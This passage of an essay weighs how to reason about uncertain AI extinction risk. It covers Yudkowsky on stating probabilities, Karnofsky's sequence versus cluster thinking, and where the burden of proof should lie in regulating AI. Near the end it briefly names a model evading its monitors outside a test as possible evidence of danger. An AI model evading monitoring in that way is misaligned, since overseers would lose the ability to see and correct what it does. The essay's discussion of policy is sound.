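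In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky thought that stating informal judgments as probabilities could make matters worse. His rule was that "numbers should come from numbers". A person running to catch a ball does better by trusting her eyes than by estimating the probability of each landing spot, and he thought gut feelings about risk could be similar.

Yudkowsky's main example was a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker put the chance that the physicists' safety argument was wrong at at least one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster in that case also at one in 1,000 or more, which makes the overall chance of disaster at least one in a million. This reasoning has the same form as the formula of Ord and colleagues. Yudkowsky would have accepted it without the figures, but he thought they made shaky reasoning look authoritative. They could also lead people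 to think that another physics paper would make the risk low enough, even though the speaker could have raised the same doubt about any paper.

He admitted that his position was inconsistent. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him far more than the collider did, yet he doubted that he could make a million equally secure statements and be wrong only once. He saw no point in changing one judgement to match the other, since that would make him consistent without making him more accurate. He also agreed that turning feelings into numbers can expose contradictions, and that a number with any real numerical basis is probably better than a vague feeling.

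The tournament results count against his rule as a general one. The forecasters broke it by mostly turning judgement into numbers, but their numbers contained information that verbal categories would have lost. His objection is stronger against figures like the speaker's, because nobody has practice at estimating how often a well-checked physical theory turns out to be wrong in a way that destroys the world. Most estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are more like the speaker's figures in this respect than the tournament's.

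Karnofsky proposed a way to use such numbers without relying on them too heavily. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways to make a decision. In sequence thinking, a person puts her best guess for every question into a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to its robustness, meaning how unlikely it is to change with further information and thought.

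In his example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then makes deductions for uncertainty. She halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, leaving a quarter. She cuts the estimate for the space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. The space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, as it easily could be if she counts everyone who might live in space. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak point in favour of the research. She might still choose the vaccines, because expert opinion and the record of similar charities both favour them.

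An estimate of AI risk multiplied by the value of all future generations has the same weakness as the calculation about space. A cluster thinker wouldn't approve an expensive precaution on that basis alone. She would be more willing if there were other reasons for it, for example that it would have prevented past incidents.

However, limiting the weight of uncertain arguments could lead people to dismiss a real danger that has no precedent. Cluster thinking favours conventional wisdom and past experience, which may be poor guides to an AI more capable than its makers. Karnofsky also acknowledged that a cluster thinker often can't say exactly why she prefers an option, which is a problem for a government that needs to explain why it is restricting people's freedom. He therefore recommended sequence thinking for discussion, because it makes assumptions visible, and cluster thinking for the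 final decision. This seems right for AI risk, because people can write down their numbers, argue about them and correct the contradictions without having to do whatever the product of those numbers implies.

### The burden of proof

If the range of estimates includes the threshold and nobody can narrow it, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Requiring unanimity before changing course favours whatever people are already doing, and the burden of proof determines what people should do by default.

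Many people would put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer creates the risk, profits from the system and knows most about it, so it is in the best position to investigate. When the harm could be permanent, wrongly releasing a model is also worse than wrongly delaying one, since a company can still release a safe model later but nobody can undo an extinction. The Code of Practice is broadly consistent with this view. It cites the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and lets a developer proceed only after finding the risks acceptable. But it lets the developer write the standard that its own evidence has to meet.

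A developer can't prove something that nobody knows how to calculate. If a regulator demands a demonstrated risk below one in a million and no method can demonstrate it, the requirement amounts to a ban. As Yudkowsky argued about the collider, a critic can always say that the safety argument might contain a mistake, so he wanted people to debate the general rule instead. A rule against every experiment whose safety argument could be wrong would stop most new physics, and a similar rule would stop most new technology, including AI that might save lives.

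Others would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. People are normally free to build things unless someone can show that they are dangerous, and a speculative probability is a poor reason to take that freedom away. The harm from restriction is also more certain than the harm it is meant to prevent. This approach works well when people can observe and repair the harm, because evidence accumulates before much goes wrong, but if a catastrophe came without warning, the evidence that justified a restriction would arrive too late. The approach also rewards companies for not looking for dangers, because outsiders can't show that a danger exists if only the developer can run the necessary tests.

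Both sides could make the burden of proof possible to meet by agreeing on the evidence before a dispute begins. A regulator who expects developers to show that a model is safe enough can list the tests, safeguards and incident records that would satisfy it. People who expect critics to show danger can specify which events short of a catastrophe they would accept as proof, such as a model evading its monitors outside a test. The Code already requires something similar of developers, who must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold.
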